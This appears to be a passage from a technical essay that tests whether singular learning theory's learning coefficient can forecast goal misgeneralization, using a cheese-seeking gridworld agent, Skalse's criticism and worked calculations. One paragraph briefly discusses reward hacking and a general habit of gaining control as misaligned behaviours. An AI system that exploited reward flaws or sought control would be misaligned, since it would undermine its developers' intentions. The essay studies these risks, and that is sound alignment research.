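The experiment uses an 11 by 11 grid without inner walls. The cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and in a random cell with probability α. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step after the first. The network has 15 convolutional layers, and training uses a basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely if high reward followed them.

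Most of the analysis covers 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, values chosen because they gave the largest share of runs with three distinct stages. Regret stayed roughly level within each stage, and between stages it dropped quickly while λ̂ jumped.

| Stage | Behavior | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
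| 3 | straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The theory predicts this pattern for unequal losses. As in the toy model of superposition, it is weak evidence, since training lowers regret by design and later policies respond to more features of the grid. In modular addition, λ̂ and the weight norm followed much the same curve, which left open whether λ̂ reflected anything more than the size of the weights. Here the two differed, as the weight norm rose smoothly from about 70 to 77 and did not fall when λ̂ fell late in the third stage.

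The estimates for the third stage come from a very wide neighborhood around the trained policy. The sampler used nβ = 1,000, so a λ̂ of 329 means that the sampled policies had an average regret 0.33 higher than the trained one. The corner policy from the previous stage, which misses the cheese in about 71 percent of the random layouts, has a regret of about 0.37. Networks sampled near the cheese-seeking solution therefore performed almost as badly as the corner policy.

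If n is the number of trajectories, the formula predicts the switch from the corner to the cheese much too early. With a λ̂ gap of 203 and a regret gap of 0.37, the posterior should switch at about 4,600 trajectories if the constants are equal. That is within the first training step, since each step used 9,600. But the run that the paper plots was not yet seeking the cheese at step 2,000, after 19 million trajectories. The formula could explain this only if each trajectory added less than 0.001 to n.

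According to the paper, a higher α gives the network more incentive to leave the first stage, so it should leave sooner. But in the formula the researchers fitted to the time between the first two stages, each additional 0.1 of α delays the move by about 69 steps. For the prediction to hold, the gap in λ or in the constants would have to grow with α.

### Policies with equal regret

For goal misgeneralization, we need to know whether λ̂ separates policies that score the same. An experiment in an appendix comes close to testing this. It takes networks trained on mixed layouts and estimates λ̂ again using only layouts with the cheese in the corner, where the corner policy and the cheese policy both have almost no regret.

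The switch between the two policies often appeared as a spike in λ̂ or a sudden change in its slope. But λ̂ varied much more within each stage, and between runs, than it did on the mixed layouts. The paper suggests that better sampler settings might help. It gives no average λ̂ for either policy. The experiment therefore does not establish which policy has the lower λ.

The two policies also did not score equally during training. These networks learned to seek the cheese because training rewarded it, and the researchers removed the layouts that distinguish the policies only when they estimated λ̂. To test the theory directly, researchers would estimate λ̂ for both policies on corner-only layouts, predict which policy training will select, and then train new networks on those layouts. We already know that such networks go to the corner, so for the theory to hold, the corner policy must have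 the lower λ, or else a lower constant term.

### From a solution to a goal

To forecast which goal training will select, one would need four things:

1. a list of the candidate goals
2. a measurement of λ for each candidate before training ends
3. an optimizer that follows the free-energy ranking
4. a region of parameter space that corresponds to "pursues goal A"

The toy cases support these steps unevenly.

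| Case | Candidates listed | λ known in advance | Optimizer follows the ranking | Solution matches a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition | 18 families, perhaps not all | exact for three, estimated for the rest | no, many runs got stuck | yes |
| Modular addition | memorizing and Fourier | no reliable ranking | often, but the learning rate matters | partly, since circuits vary |
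| In-context regression | ridge and dMMSE | estimated from finished networks | right order, wrong timing | partly, some networks end in between |
| Balanced brackets | two rules | estimated before retraining | shifted as intended | often not, many scores are intermediate |
| Gridworld | stages found by watching runs | estimated from trained networks | right order, wrong timing | for behavior, not for weights |

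Goals make the first and last steps harder. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent learned to reach a target that was always in the top right corner of a grid with lava in a fixed place. Its policy was a small decision tree, so the rule it learned could be read directly. The agent kept an empty cell on its left, in effect following the wall, and avoided lava. When the target or the lava moved, it got stuck. An observer who listed only "seek the target" and "seek the corner" as candidates would have missed the policy that training selected, and it is doubtful that this policy pursues any goal.

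Goals can also vary by degrees. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a gridworld in which agents collect apples, avoid monsters and can pick up shields. Agents trained on 25-step episodes and tested on longer ones collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. The paper places their goal in the middle of a spectrum. If the tradeoff between apples and shields can take any value, there is no obvious boundary for the region whose free energy we want.

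The second step is difficult in practice because estimating λ̂ for a goal requires a network that already pursues it. In the gridworld, the experimenters could produce a cheese-seeking network by varying the layouts. A developer who can train a network to pursue the intended goal that reliably has less need to predict which goal training will lead to.

### How far the theory bears on alignment

*You Are What You Eat* argues that this research matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Common alignment methods, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or on human preferences, change the training data. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how the network behaves in new situations. The paper's main example is a simple, misaligned solution that competes with a complex, aligned one. When the number of training samples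 n is small, the posterior can favor the simple solution even if the training objective specifies the intended behavior perfectly. This applies to real training only if the analogy between SGD and the posterior holds.

Because the losses in the example are unequal, more data would eventually favor the aligned solution. If we assume that the gap in λ stays at 203 and ignore the constants, the gridworld estimates put the switch at 4,600 trajectories when 60 percent of layouts have random cheese positions, and at about 420,000 when 1 percent do. If no layouts have random positions, the switch never happens. Training longer can therefore help if the data contain some distinguishing situations, but if they contain none, the developer has to add them.

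*You Are What You Eat* also answers the objection that alignment may not require such understanding, arguing that society should not expect to manage a powerful technology safely with shallow, empirical knowledge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer a partial counterexample. They train the agent against an adversary that searches for layouts where the agent's regret is high. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. In their gridworlds, this reduced goal misgeneralization without estimating λ, though not in every case. The method requires developers to generate situations that distinguish the intended goal from the alternatives and to reward the right behavior in them.

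*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* extends the argument to resource acquisition and to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how its reward is measured. A general habit of gaining control might be simpler to represent than many task-specific policies, so the posterior might put more weight on it despite its higher regret. The paper does not measure λ for either behavior.

### Skalse's criticism and the replies

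Joar Skalse's 2023 post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, disputes the link between λ and simplicity. The functions a Bayesian learner favors depend on its prior and on which function each parameter setting computes. Skalse argues that Watanabe's theorems apply to almost any choice of these, so they cannot explain why neural networks in particular generalize well.

Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials up to degree four. Each of the five coefficients is the product of one to five parameters that it shares with no other coefficient. If the only data point is x = 1, y = 1, both the constant 1 and x⁴ fit it. Skalse claims that a complicated solution has the lowest λ because more directions around it leave the function unchanged.

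Skalse's example does not work as he describes it. At x = 1 the output is the sum of the five coefficients, and one coefficient is a single parameter, so the loss is a square in one direction and λ is 1/2 at every solution. If the data covered many values of x, each coefficient would add 1/2 whether or not it was zero, giving 5/2 for every polynomial. Counting free directions gives the wrong λ here, as it did for the crossing lines of the one-neuron network. His general point still holds, as Lau and colleagues' lookup-table example shows.

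Murfet accepted the general point in the comments. He explained that λ concerns how much information it takes to refine an almost correct setting in a particular model, which need not match the function's Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks singular learning theory is close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but far from explaining why neural networks do so on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was his criticism. Both expect the theory to be more useful for explaining sudden changes during training.

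Goal selection falls under the second question. Whether a network will seek the corner or the cheese depends on λ for this architecture and this data, and no general theorem gives those values. A measured λ̂ reflects the architecture, so Skalse's objection applies less to forecasts based on measurement. It applies fully to the inference that a goal will have a low λ because it sounds simple to us. One commenter gave a reason to expect some agreement between simplicity and low λ, because a function that needs few neurons leaves the others free, which lowers λ. Skalse also thinks the two probably go together in neural networks, but he regards this as an assumption that the theory does not prove.

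Skalse does not object to treating SGD as Bayesian, because he considers the two similar in practice. Another commenter disagreed because networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize. The response was that memorizing has some posterior probability, so it should happen sometimes, and what matters is how often. In the toy model of superposition, at least, the runs that got stuck at 4-gons showed that how often SGD reaches a solution can be far from its posterior probability.

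*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a different objection, that with finite data the free-energy formula's errors may be exponentially large in the number of parameters. A short calculation shows how much this could matter for goals.

### A forecast that the constants can reverse

Suppose a corner policy and a cheese policy have the same training regret, with λ = 40 for the corner and λ = 43 for the cheese. At n = 10,000 trajectories, their free energies differ by 3 log 10,000, or 27.6. If the constant terms are equal, the odds are 10¹² to 1 in favor of the corner.

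The prior alone could reverse this. A normal prior of variance 1 adds half the squared weight norm to the constant term, as in the toy model. The gridworld networks had norms of around 75. If the corner network's norm were 75.4 and the cheese network's were 75.0, the corner network's constant term would be about 30 higher, and the posterior would favor the cheese network.

The corner policy's advantage in the odds could also be canceled if the regret rises more steeply around it. If λ is half the number of directions that raise the regret, the corner policy has 80 such directions. Suppose the regret rises twice as steeply in each of them as it does in the matching direction around the cheese policy. Each doubling shrinks the corner region by a factor of √2, so all 80 together shrink it by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², which is just enough to cancel the advantage.

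Even the unit of reward affects the odds. If the two policies' λ differed by 3, making the cheese worth ten points instead of one would multiply the odds of the corner policy by 1,000, although neither policy's behavior would change.

Measurement error is another weak point, because the gap that decides this case is only 3. By Lau and colleagues' formula, the random choice of examples alone gives each λ̂ an error of about 1.5 at this n. The gridworld estimates varied by far more than 3 between checkpoints and runs.

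These problems all concern the posterior, but SGD can make the forecast wrong even if the posterior odds are correct, as the missing step from the 5-gon to the 6-gon showed. Suppose the cheese policy, like the 5-gon, sits in a region where the gradient vanishes, and every run from ordinary starting weights reaches that region first. All the runs would then end up seeking the cheese, even though the posterior odds against that policy were 10¹² to 1.
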